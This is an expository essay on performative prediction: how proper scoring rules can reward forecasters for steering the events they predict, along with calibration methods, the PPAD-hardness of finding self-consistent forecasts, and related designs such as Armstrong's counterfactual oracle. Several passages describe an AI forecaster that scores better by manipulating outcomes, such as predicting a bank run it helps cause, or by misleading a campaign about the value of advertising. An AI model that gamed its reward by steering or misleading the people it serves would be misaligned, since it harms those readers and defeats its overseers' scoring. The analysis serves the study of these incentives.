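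### Why accuracy can pay better than honesty

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast based on the outcome. It is strictly proper if announcing the true probability gives a higher expected score than any other announcement, assuming the forecast doesn't affect the event. Negative squared error and the log score are strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the forecast has no effect. Chan (2022) had already found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating yes-or-no events.

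In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The outcome map is

f(p) = p - 1.5(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9),

so the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Announcing 0.1 gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing a certain run makes the chance of one 0.946, so the forecast is wrong only 5.4 per cent of the time and the expected squared error is 0.054. No other announcement does better. A system that minimised squared error would therefore predict a certain run, although it could have made an honest forecast of 0.1 come true.

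The two-part formula shows why a forecaster can score better by moving away from a self-consistent forecast. If the forecast moves a small distance s, the squared residual grows in proportion to s², but the variance of the outcome changes in proportion to s. A small enough move in the right direction therefore reduces the variance by more than it increases the squared residual. The exceptions are when the outcome's probability doesn't respond to small changes in the forecast or is exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a similar result for any number of outcomes. If the outcome map is smooth and drawn at random under mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

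Even when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error may not be self-consistent. Suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the true chance of the event f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p. The self-consistent forecast is 0.3, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.233, which makes the true chance 0.287 and leaves a residual of 0.053.

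For yes-or-no events under squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues bound the residual of the best-scoring forecast by L times the forecast's distance from 0.5, where L is the Lipschitz constant. In this example, the bound is 0.2 × 0.267, or 0.053, which is exactly the residual. No forecast is more than 0.5 from 0.5, so the residual is never above L/2. L must therefore be at most 0.02 to guarantee a residual of at most 0.01 for every map. If L is below 1, the forecast is at most L/(2(1 - L)) from the self-consistent one.

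A forecaster can also have a large effect on events while keeping the residual tiny. With the earlier map f(p) = 0.99p + 0.001, announcing 0 instead of the self-consistent 0.1 gives the lowest expected squared error. It lowers the true chance from 0.1 to 0.001, but the residual is only 0.001, so a check on the residual wouldn't catch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, which means reducing the loss by changing the data instead of learning to predict them.

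### Changing the scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a suitable scoring rule can make the residual as small as we like. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true chance is p. The slope of G determines how much the forecaster gains by changing the chance of the event, and its curvature determines the penalty for a false report. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, its residual is

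|f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p),

where the dashes stand for first and second derivatives. If G(p) is e^(Kp), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the residual is at most L/K. With L = 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, K must be 50.

The penalty for a small false report is then about 4,200 times as large when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this imbalance, and that the ratio grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. They point out that it would be unrealistic to offer a human expert millions of dollars near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and that an AI system trained this way might predict much worse near 1/2. The rule also gives higher scores to higher probabilities, so in the bank example the forecaster would choose a forecast near 0.9 over one near 0.1.

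With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small residual. For small L, the principal must accept an error at least proportional to L.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random linear maps for an event with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast under squared error for 948 of them. The average residual, in straight-line distance, was 0.100, and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance to the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. Fixed points of these linear maps are easy to find, so the errors came from the incentive, not the difficulty of the search.

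### Other ways to reward forecasters

Boeken and colleagues suggest paying the forecaster for a small residual alone. Suppose the forecaster announces p, n independent outcomes follow, and the event happens in a fraction m of them. The penalty is

(m - p)² - m(1 - m)/(n - 1).

The second term cancels the effect of chance on average, so the expected penalty equals the squared residual, and the forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast, which a single election can't provide. It also gives the forecaster little reason to look for an equilibrium. With the bandwagon map, moving the forecast from 0.30 to 1 reduces the expected penalty by only 0.0001.

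Another option is to choose each forecast as if its effect on events were already fixed. Repeatedly publishing the last outcome does this, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that the result then depends on the starting point rather than on which outcome scores best. Bengio and colleagues likewise want to train their predictor so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its forecasts. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the surrounding software chooses between them by published criteria. These methods remove the incentive to steer events, but someone still has to find a self-consistent forecast.

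A forecaster can sometimes avoid the search by making the forecast conditional on the reader's decision. Suppose a campaign's chance of winning is 0.5 if it buys advertisements and 0.25 if it doesn't, and the forecast affects the result only through that choice. Neither chance depends on the forecast, so the forecaster can correctly announce both.

However, the forecaster still has an incentive to mislead, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 with an example using the same probabilities. The forecaster can announce a probability of 0.2 with advertisements and 0.25 without, so the campaign doesn't buy any. This lowers the expected squared error from 0.25 to about 0.19. The forecast for the campaign's actual choice has a residual of zero, and nobody sees what the advertisements would have achieved.

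Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each for beating the others' average score. A more predictable result raises all their scores equally, so none gains from steering the campaign towards it. If one forecaster understates the value of the advertisements, a rival can outscore it by announcing the true chance. Hudson proves that if the campaign acts on the most favourable forecast for each option, it makes the best choice in every equilibrium. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances.

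Some forecasters have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent who reports a project's chance of success, is rewarded for accuracy, and also benefits if the project goes ahead. With squared error, exaggerating by 0.01 lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.0001, so even a tiny benefit from approval makes this worthwhile. If approval is worth 0.01 on the same scale, the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.1 to get it.

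The person approving projects can allow for this. If projects are worth approving when their chance of success is above 0.30, the approver can set the bar at 0.40. Agents whose projects have a true chance between 0.30 and 0.40 will claim 0.40, while those below 0.30 would lose more in accuracy than they would gain from approval. The approver then makes the right decision on every project, even though some reports are too high by as much as ten percentage points.

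## Can a forecaster avoid the search by randomising or by learning from its record?

A forecaster who picks forecasts at random can easily be right on average, even when a self-consistent forecast is hard to find, because the errors cancel out. Each individual forecast may still be badly wrong. Learning from past errors can give a stronger guarantee called calibration, which takes little computation when each person reacts to a single published number. When people may react to every number in a long published list, achieving the strongest versions of calibration again requires searching for a fixed point.

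### Right on average

An expected fixed point is a probability distribution over forecasts whose average forecast equals its average outcome. The forecaster draws one forecast from this distribution and publishes it, and people react to that forecast. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) gives a short algorithm for finding an approximate expected fixed point. The forecaster starts with any forecast, uses each outcome as the next forecast until there are L forecasts, and picks one of them at random.

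For the complacent party with f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p, a forecaster who starts at 0.8 and uses each outcome as the next forecast gives the forecasts 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Their outcomes are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55. When we subtract the sum of the forecasts from the sum of the outcomes, everything cancels except the last outcome and the first forecast, so the average outcome minus the average forecast is (0.55 - 0.8)/4, or about -0.06.

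The same cancellation works for any outcome map. If no two permitted forecasts are more than D apart, the averages differ by at most D/L after L forecasts. If we measure the distance between two forecasts by their largest gap in any district, D is 1, so 100 forecasts bring the averages within 0.01 of each other in every district. This holds whether there are three districts or 435, and however strongly people react.

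The outcome map doesn't even have to be continuous. In the earlier example, donors make victory certain when the forecast is below 0.5 and defeat certain otherwise. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a forecaster who announces 0 half the time and 1 half the time is right on average.

That example also shows how weak the guarantee is. With f(p) = 1 - p and a first forecast of 0, the algorithm forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5, but every forecast is off by 1, the largest possible error. A forecast of 0.5 would have been exactly right.

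Publishing the lottery's average forecast helps only for some maps. If f is linear, the average forecast produces the average outcome, so it is approximately self-consistent. If f(p) = 1 - p² and the algorithm starts at 0, it again alternates between 0 and 1, but announcing their average, 0.5, produces an outcome of 0.75.

The short algorithm needs about 1/ε steps for a tolerance of ε, which is too slow for dozens of digits of precision. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that runs in time polynomial in the number of published quantities and the number of digits. It relies on an algorithm called "ellipsoid against hope", which searches for something that doesn't exist and uses the failed search to construct a solution.

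In the district setting, the algorithm looks for a set of weights, one per district, that makes the weighted sum of outcome minus forecast negative for every possible forecast. No such weights exist, because for any weights the forecaster can announce 0 in every district with a positive weight and 1 in every other district. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted sum for that forecast can't be negative. The ellipsoid method tries many sets of weights and finds such a forecast for each one. A suitable lottery over these forecasts has average errors close to zero in every district.

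This lottery can be limited to forecasts made up entirely of zeros and ones. With a single published number, the forecaster needs only f(0) and f(1), and announces 1 with probability f(0)/(1 + f(0) - f(1)), unless 0 and 1 are both self-consistent. The average forecast then exactly equals the average outcome, but the method ignores how people react to forecasts between 0 and 1.

These methods do not give the forecaster a quick way to find a self-consistent forecast. The lottery contains few enough forecasts for the forecaster to test each one with a query. If, for every map, at least one of them had a small residual, testing them all would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. So unless PPAD is easy, there are maps for which no forecast in the lottery has a small residual.

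### Correlated equilibrium and stricter averages

Game theorists made a similar trade when they replaced Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Players randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, but in a correlated equilibrium they may follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other, provided nobody gains by disobeying it. The conditions are linear in the probabilities of the combined actions, so linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time when the game's payoff table is of modest size.

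Players can also reach correlated equilibria by learning. A player considers rules for revising their play, such as "whenever you would have chosen A, choose B instead", and tries to play so that following any of these rules would not have earned them noticeably more. In the standard method, the player looks for a strategy that a given rule leaves unchanged, since following the rule then gains nothing. Such a strategy is easy to find if the rules are linear. For more complicated rules, Zhang and colleagues showed that a lottery over strategies is enough if the rule leaves it unchanged on average. They also proved that the learning problem is PPAD-hard if the player must commit to a single strategy, even when the rules are quadratic.

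We can ask more of a forecast than matching averages. A forecast is ε-stable if no move towards another permitted forecast would reduce the loss on the current data at a rate above ε. This kind of condition is called a variational inequality. In *Expected Variational Inequalities*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) require it to hold only on average over a lottery, for every replacement rule in some chosen set.

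The simplest rules always replace the forecast with the same number, and even these exclude the lottery between 0 and 1 for f(p) = 1 - p. If the replacement is 0.5, the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 whether the forecaster draws 0 or 1, far above any small ε. For this map, a lottery passes only if its variance is at most ε/2, which forces nearly all forecasts close to 0.5.

The problem's difficulty depends on how flexible the rules are. If the replacement may be any linear function of the forecast, an algorithm can still find a suitable lottery in time polynomial in the number of quantities and digits. With quadratic functions, the problem becomes PPAD-hard, even at a constant tolerance. If every rule is allowed, a rule can correct each forecast in the lottery separately, so nearly all the forecasts must satisfy the original condition.

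Approximate solutions also exist for discontinuous maps, as long as the rules change gradually with the forecast. In the donors' example, a forecaster can choose between 0.499 and 0.5 with equal probability. Each forecast is still wrong by about 0.5, but in opposite directions, and a gradual rule treats the two forecasts almost identically, so the errors nearly cancel on average.

### Learning from past errors

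A bettor can easily exploit a forecaster who is right only on average. If the forecaster alternates between 0 and 1 and the outcome is always the opposite, the bettor bets on the event whenever the forecast is 0 and wins every time. Calibration protects the forecaster against this strategy, because when a calibrated forecaster says p, the event happens a fraction p of the time, for every p.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be approximately calibrated in the long run, whatever the events turn out to be. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a particularly simple procedure for yes-or-no events. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1, and records how often the event followed each one. If some forecast's record is exactly right, the forecaster announces it again. Otherwise there must be two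 neighbouring forecasts where the lower has been too low and the higher too high, and the forecaster chooses between them at random.

Suppose N is 10. The event happened on 10 of the 20 occasions when the forecast was 0.4, but on only 6 of the 20 occasions when it was 0.5, so 0.4 was too low by 0.1 and 0.5 was too high by 0.2. The forecaster now announces 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.5 with probability 1/3, so that the past errors cancel when weighted by these probabilities. If the event happens, the record of 0.4 tends to worsen and that of 0.5 tends to improve. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. Either way, they nearly balance. In the long run, the average calibration error is at most 1/(2N), or 0.05 here, which is the best possible guarantee on this grid.

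Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the forecaster corrects the past record without trying to work out what will happen next, and so needs no model of the events.

### Forecasts that people see before they act

The guarantee fails if people can see the forecaster's random choice before they act. Suppose the donors respond to each announcement, so that the party always wins when the forecaster draws 0.4 and always loses when the forecaster draws 0.5. Changing the probability of drawing each number does not help, because the party's win rate after each forecast stays the same.

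*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls a forecast leaky if people learn it before choosing their actions. The published forecasts discussed here are all leaky, since they affect events only because people read them.

A forecaster can meet a weaker standard, smooth calibration, even if its forecasts leak. This standard pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with what happened. In Foster and Hart's example, it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 per cent and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 per cent. Each forecast is far off when judged separately, but together they give 90 rainy days out of 300, or exactly 30 per cent. Against the donors, a forecaster can be smoothly calibrated by alternating between 49.99 and 50.01 per cent.

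Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration without randomising. Leaking the forecast is then harmless, because anyone who knows the procedure could have computed it themselves.

But if people's reactions follow a fixed continuous outcome map f, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must end up near the fixed points of f. Whenever the forecast is close to some value c, the outcome is close to f(c), because f is continuous. The average outcome on those occasions is therefore also close to f(c). Smooth calibration requires that average to be close to c, so f(c) must be close to c. Most of the forecasts must therefore be approximately self-consistent. A procedure that achieves this for every continuous map must find fixed points, so it faces the same computational difficulty as any other method of finding them.

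Foster and Hart (2021) divide calibrated procedures into two families by what the forecaster must compute each round. In the first, the forecaster plays an imaginary game against an opponent who chooses the outcome. If the opponent committed to some odds, the forecaster could announce a forecast close to them. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single lottery over forecasts therefore works against every outcome, and linear programming finds it. In the second, the forecaster needs one forecast that works without a lottery, and its existence depends on Brouwer's theorem.

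| | Minimax procedures | Fixed-point procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | random | deterministic |
| Task in each round | solve a linear programme | find a fixed point |
| Guarantee | ordinary calibration, if the draw stays hidden | smooth calibration, even if the forecast is public |
| Play among people who respond well to the forecasts | correlated equilibrium, averaged over time | close to Nash equilibrium in most rounds |

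The distinction hardly matters for a single published number, because bisection finds the fixed point. For many numbers, the linear programme in a minimax procedure can be far too large to write down. For example, a grid with ten levels for each of 435 districts has 10⁴³⁵ points.

### Hazan and Kakade's theorem

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, used the connection with fixed points to prove a hardness theorem for deterministic forecasts of an event with d possible outcomes. Their standard, weak calibration, resembles smooth calibration. It divides the set of forecasts into small simplices of diameter at most ε and splits each forecast among the corners of the simplex that contains it.

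Suppose an algorithm reduces the average calibration error to ε^c, whatever the outcomes, for some constant c > 0 and every ε. If its total running time over all rounds is polynomial in d and 1/ε, then a randomised algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

The proof uses the forecasting algorithm to find a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game with d actions each, the algorithm forecasts which of the d² pairs of actions the players will choose. Both players then reply to the forecast, and the algorithm receives their actions as feedback. An exact best reply can change abruptly when the forecast changes slightly, so each player instead averages their best replies to all forecasts within a small distance δ of the published one. This makes the replies continuous and lowers a player's payoff by at most 2dδ compared with an exact best reply.

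Forecasts in the same small simplex now lead to nearly the same replies. If the algorithm is well calibrated, the average play after forecasts near a corner must match that corner, so the corner is close to the players' reply to it. Hazan and Kakade pick a round at random, then a corner near that round's forecast. With probability above one half, the players' replies to this corner form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than four times the calibration error plus 22dε^(1/3) by deviating.

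The second term shows how fine the calibration has to be. For a game with ten actions per player, limiting the possible gain to 0.1 requires an ε of about 10⁻¹⁰, even if the calibration error is zero. The theorem therefore concerns forecasters who want high precision as well as many outcomes. Hazan and Kakade's proof requires ε to be below 1/d³. They left open whether randomised forecasters could do better, and how many rounds calibration takes if computing time is unlimited.

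### Calibration for many quantities at once

*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) gives a randomised procedure for forecasting an event with d outcomes. To be calibrated within a tolerance ε, it needs about d^(1/ε²) rounds, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, whereas earlier procedures needed about (1/ε)^d. For a fixed ε, the number of rounds is now polynomial in d, and each round takes very little computing.

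Each day, Peng's forecaster copies a randomly chosen member of a group of simpler forecasters. Each simple forecaster announces how often each outcome has occurred over a recent period, whose length differs between forecasters. If the frequencies change a lot from one period to the next, a forecaster that uses long periods does badly. But the outcomes within each shorter period must then be more uniform than the outcomes overall, which makes them easier to predict. The outcomes can't keep getting more uniform at every scale, so most of the simple forecasters have small errors.

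*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to other sets of forecasts, but its bound was still exponential in d for d separate yes-or-no events, such as the results in d districts. *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, October 2026) removed the exponential dependence on d with a procedure that needs d^O(1/ε) rounds for either kind of forecast.

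After each round of the procedure, the forecaster stores a weighted average of all the outcomes so far. The weights are 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, scaled to add up to 1, with the largest on the most recent round. The forecaster then picks the next forecast at random from the stored averages, using the same weights. If a party has won, lost and won again, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the stored averages are 1, 0.25 and about 0.78. The forecaster announces 0.78 with probability 0.65, 0.25 with probability 0.22 and 1 with probability 0.13.

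Even with polynomial growth, this is impractical for a forecast of the whole House of Representatives. If we ignore the constant in the exponent, forecasting 435 districts takes about 190,000 rounds at a tolerance of 0.5 and 2 × 10²⁶ rounds at 0.1.

These results are consistent with Hazan and Kakade's theorem, which covers only deterministic forecasters. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/d, however, d^(1/ε) is no longer polynomial in d. Peng also proved that every procedure needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds, so at that accuracy ordinary calibration takes too many observations even with unlimited computing power.

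The new procedures also need the draw to stay hidden. In Fishelson and Mohri's version, whoever determines the outcomes may see the whole lottery, but the outcome can't depend on which forecast the forecaster draws. Campaigns that read the published list and then move their money break this condition. The procedures therefore don't solve the problem of finding self-consistent forecasts, although they do solve another hard forecasting problem.

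### One person, one number

Perdomo finds an efficient forecasting method that works even when people react to the published forecast. In his setting, a forecaster makes a separate prediction for each person, such as a student's chance of graduating. Whether a student graduates may depend in any way on their characteristics and their forecast. The forecasts don't affect the characteristics, and one student's forecast doesn't affect another's outcome.

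People's reactions to a forecast may change abruptly at a threshold. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a threshold. Suppose that a student graduates with probability 0.8 with extra help and 0.6 without it, and gets help only if the forecast is below 0.7. Then no forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast below 0.7 makes the true probability 0.8, and any other forecast makes it 0.6.

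Perdomo asks for forecasts that pass a chosen collection of tests. A test c assigns a weight between -1 and 1 to each combination of characteristics x and forecast p. The forecaster passes to within ε if the average of c(x, p)(y - p) is between -ε and ε, where y is the outcome. A test that always gives weight 1 checks whether the forecasts are right on average. Another might check only the forecasts for girls, or give more weight to high forecasts.

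The forecaster first learns from n people, one at a time. For each new person, an algorithm known as K29 uses the errors on earlier people to choose a forecast. For every possible forecast p, it computes a score S(p), the sum of those errors, each weighted by how similar the earlier person's characteristics and forecast are to the new person's characteristics and p. The forecaster announces 1 if S(1) is zero or positive, and 0 if S(0) is zero or negative. Otherwise S changes sign between 0 and 1, and bisection finds a forecast where S is zero.

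K29 searches for a zero of S, which the forecaster can compute from the record, rather than for a fixed point of the unknown outcome map. S is continuous as long as the measure of similarity is, even if people's reactions are not. Perdomo therefore does not need the conditions on the outcome map that earlier work on performative prediction required.

The choice of forecast ensures that (y - p)S(p) is never positive, whatever the outcome y. The accumulated errors form a vector with one coordinate for each test. Each new error is at a right angle to this vector or points partly against it, so with k tests the vector's squared length grows by at most k each time. After n people its length is at most √(kn), and the average error on any test is at most √(k/n). The argument allows the outcome to depend on the announced forecast, so these bounds hold even if the forecast leaks.

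To make predictions for new people, the forecaster saves the rule used at each of the n steps and picks one of these rules at random each time. Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the error on every test is then at most

√(k/n) + 4√((log k + log(1/δ))/n).

With 100 tests, a million people and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.021. If a test checks only a tenth of the population, an error of 0.021 could mean an average gap of 0.21 within that group, so small groups need much more data. Halving the error takes four times as many people, which is the best possible rate even when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

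### Calibrated but uninformative

Passing the tests doesn't make the forecasts useful. Perdomo's example has no characteristics, only an outcome map with a jump:

- f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5
- f(p) = p - 0.01 if p is above 0.5

Suppose no forecast is self-consistent, and the forecaster chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a number just above it, such as 0.5001. Suppose also that the first forecast is 0.01 too low and the second is 0.01 too high. Any test that changes gradually with the forecast p gives the two almost the same weight, so their errors nearly cancel on average.

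Perdomo's forecaster passes every gradual test, but it announces about 0.5 every time, and the event happens half the time. Its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and its expected squared error is 0.25, almost the worst score possible. Announcing 0 would have made the event's probability 0.01 and the expected squared error 0.01, so a forecaster paid for accuracy would prefer to steer events.

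In this example each announcement is at least nearly right. But in the school example, the forecaster would pass the same tests by choosing between 0.699 and 0.7 with equal probability. On average, 70 per cent of students would graduate, but each student's true chance would be either 0.8 or 0.6. Whether a student got help would depend on a difference of 0.001 in the forecast, and nobody reading a forecast of "about 0.7" could tell which chance that student had.

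### Why many numbers are still hard

Perdomo also proved that forecasts which pass suitable tests are performatively stable compared with any chosen set of prediction rules. This result and the proof that finding a performatively stable point is PPAD-hard concern different problems, so they do not conflict.

In Perdomo's setting, each outcome responds to one published number. The forecaster therefore faces a separate one-dimensional problem for each student, which bisection solves. The PPAD-hardness proof relies on outcomes that depend on several published numbers at once. Perdomo's forecaster may also randomise, unlike the one in the hardness result, so it can pass the tests even when no stable single forecast exists.

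A forecaster could try the same approach on districts that affect one another. K29's guarantee holds whatever the outcomes are, so the forecaster could keep a separate record for each of 435 districts and choose each number by bisection. After enough rounds, each district's forecasts would pass any modest collection of gradual tests that use only that district's number.

Such tests can miss large errors. Suppose the forecast for district 1 is 0.4 on many occasions. The party's true chance there is 0.1 when the forecast for district 2 is also 0.4, and 0.7 when the forecast for district 2 is 0.6. If the two cases are equally common, the party wins district 1 on 40 per cent of these occasions. The record matches the forecast, even though each forecast for district 1 was wrong by 0.3.

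To catch this, a test has to use both numbers together. The score for district 1 then depends on the forecast for district 2 and vice versa, so the forecaster can no longer choose them separately by bisection and needs a fixed-point procedure. The number of tests also grows quickly with the number of districts. With ten levels for each district, checking every combination takes 100 tests for two districts and 10⁴³⁵ for the whole House.

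## What can a predictor do when a consistent forecast exists but it cannot find it?

A predictor may be able to compute the outcome map f, and so work out what any announcement would lead to, but be unable to find a fixed point of f, which would be an accurate forecast. It can then get help from someone with more computing power, publish something simpler than a full forecast, or publish a forecast it knows is slightly wrong. The predictor can easily check a helper's answer. But if there are several self-consistent forecasts, someone has to choose between them, and that can be harder than finding one.

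### Knowing the outcome without being able to announce it

In the campaign that shifts effort between two districts, the outcome map is f₁ = 0.6 - 0.3p₁ + 0.3p₂ and f₂ = 0.4 + 0.3p₁ - 0.3p₂. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5625 and 0.4375, but suppose the forecaster can't find it, as might happen with 435 districts and more complicated reactions. It plans to announce 0.5 for both, and learns from one query that the true chances would then be 0.6 and 0.4. If it announces those figures instead, the true chances become 0.54 and 0.46.

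Once the forecaster has decided to announce 0.5 for both districts, it can write the correct probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, in a sealed envelope. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recall that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions like this one, which have no effect on events, from public ones. The private prediction takes one query, while finding a consistent public one may take an exponentially long search. If readers trade at the published figure, anyone who has seen the envelope can profit by paying 0.50 for a ticket worth 0.60.

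Publishing the contents of the envelope doesn't help, because readers would then respond to those figures. The forecaster could reveal only the size of the error, announcing 0.5 for both districts and adding that each figure may be off by 0.1. That statement is true if the warning doesn't change how the campaigns react. If the warning does change their reactions, the forecaster faces a new outcome map in which the margin of error is one of the published numbers.

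### A helper with the answer

A helper with more computing power could send the forecaster the probabilities 0.5625 and 0.4375. The forecaster can check them with one query, without trusting the helper or knowing how the helper found them.

A forecaster with no simulator can still check a proposed model by using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test in which the forecaster collects data while the model is in use, finds the best model for those data, and sees whether it does any better on them than the proposed model. They also note that no similar test shows whether a model is performatively optimal, because data collected under one model generally show nothing about how another would perform once in use.

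The helper therefore has some influence over what happens, through its choice of which self-consistent forecast to send. In the bank example, f(p) = p - 1.5(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9), and the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. A helper who has bet on a run can send 0.9, which will pass the check. The forecaster could insist on a self-consistent forecast of at most 0.2, and the helper could then send 0.1. But if the helper replies that no such forecast exists, the forecaster has no quick way, in general, to tell whether that is true.

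### Choosing is harder than finding

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least some stated payoff. In 2003 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a single construction that gives many results of this kind. It turns a logical formula with n variables into a game in which each player makes one of four moves:

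- claim that some variable is true, or that it is false
- challenge a variable
- challenge a clause of the formula
- stay out

If both players make claims, each earns 1 unless the claims contradict each other. A player who challenges a variable earns 2 if the opponent makes a claim about a different variable, but 2 - n if the claim is about that variable. A player who challenges a clause earns 2 if the opponent's claim fails to satisfy the clause, and 2 - n if it satisfies it. A player who stays out earns 1 if the opponent enters and 0 if the opponent also stays out. In every other case a player gets -2.

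Both players staying out is an equilibrium, because neither gains by entering alone. In any other equilibrium, both players must make only claims, and those claims must never contradict each other. Otherwise, at least one player would do better by staying out.

Suppose the formula has three variables. Challenging a variable x earns 2 - 3q on average, where q is the chance that the opponent's claim is about x. This is more than 1 if q is below 1/3, so each player must make claims about each variable exactly a third of the time. Because the claims never conflict, they assign a single value, true or false, to each variable. If that assignment failed to satisfy some clause, challenging the clause would always earn 2. The second kind of equilibrium therefore exists only if the formula can be satisfied, and any satisfying assignment gives one.

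In this game, the forecast that both players will stay out is self-consistent, so a commentator can publish it immediately. Finding out whether it is the only self-consistent forecast is as hard as satisfiability. Roughgarden (2009) notes in *Computing Equilibria* that the questions Gilboa and Zemel studied can all be solved in polynomial time for correlated equilibria.

The forecaster could instead adopt a rule that picks out one self-consistent forecast. A natural rule is to imagine the audience growing gradually from nobody to everybody. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.3 without a forecast, and that when a share t of depositors see the forecast p, the chance is

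(1 - t) × 0.3 + t × f(p).

With no audience, the only consistent forecast is 0.3. It falls to 0.25 when about half the depositors see it, 0.2 when about 70 per cent do, and 0.1 when everyone does. If the chance without a forecast were 0.7, the same process would end at 0.9. The rule has some appeal because it selects the forecast that events were already tending towards.

With more complicated maps, the path can double back, and the forecaster then has to shrink the imaginary audience for a while before growing it again. The bonus in the Lemke-Howson algorithm can reverse direction in the same way. Methods that follow a solution while gradually changing an easy problem into a hard one are called homotopy methods. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2011 that finding the solution such a method reaches is PSPACE-complete. They proved the same for a procedure that John Harsanyi and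 Reinhard Selten proposed for choosing between the equilibria of a game. Finding the forecast that a homotopy method reaches is therefore probably harder than finding just any self-consistent forecast.

### Publishing something simpler

A forecaster without a helper can publish fewer numbers. In the two districts, f₁ + f₂ is always 1, so the forecaster can announce that the party should expect to win one of the two seats. This is right whatever the campaigns believe about each district. For the whole House, the forecaster could publish only the expected number of seats and find a consistent value by bisection, which takes nine queries to narrow the range from 435 seats to less than one.

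If a forecaster publishes only a total, a campaign can't use the forecast to decide where to spend its money. The forecaster must also know how people react to a total, and the map from full lists of district forecasts to outcomes doesn't contain that information. Readers will estimate the missing district figures from polls or guesswork, and these estimates affect the result.

The predictor can also keep the full list but show it to fewer people. If a share t of the audience sees the forecast and everyone else behaves as they would have without it, the Lipschitz constant falls from L to tL. With L = 5 and t = 0.15, it is 0.75. If we measure distance by the largest gap in any district, republishing in a simulator then brings the residual below 0.01 within 17 rounds, even for 435 districts.

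This forecast is accurate only while the other 85 per cent don't see it. If it leaks, L returns to 5 and the forecast may be badly wrong. The forecaster also gives the chosen readers an advantage. That may be acceptable for a campaign's internal polling but not for an official economic forecast.

The forecaster can also predict what would happen if it published nothing. Suppose that without a forecast the campaigns treat both districts as even, which makes the party's chances 0.6 and 0.4. The forecaster can publish these figures with the label "without this forecast". If the campaigns respond to them as they would to any forecast, the actual chances become 0.54 and 0.46, but the statement is still true because it describes what would have happened without the forecast. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to search for a self-consistent forecast.

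Readers want to know about the world they live in, but a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can't be scored against that world. Stuart Armstrong's proposal for a "counterfactual oracle" addresses the scoring problem. The system withholds its answer at random on a few occasions, and designers reward it for accuracy only on those. If it withholds one answer in 100, it must make about 10,000 forecasts to get 100 scored results, and people have to manage without the forecast each time one is scored.

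### Publishing the outcome map

The forecaster could publish f itself and let readers see what each possible forecast would lead to. For the two districts, this means publishing the two equations. If 435 districts react linearly, f has 435² + 435 = 189,660 coefficients, and describing more complicated reactions requires a computer program.

Publishing f passes the search on to the readers. They can solve two equations, but if the forecaster can't find a fixed point of a large map, most readers won't either. Also, f describes how people react to a list of probabilities, and they may react quite differently to the publication of f itself. A campaign that receives the map might use it to work out which false forecast would help it most.

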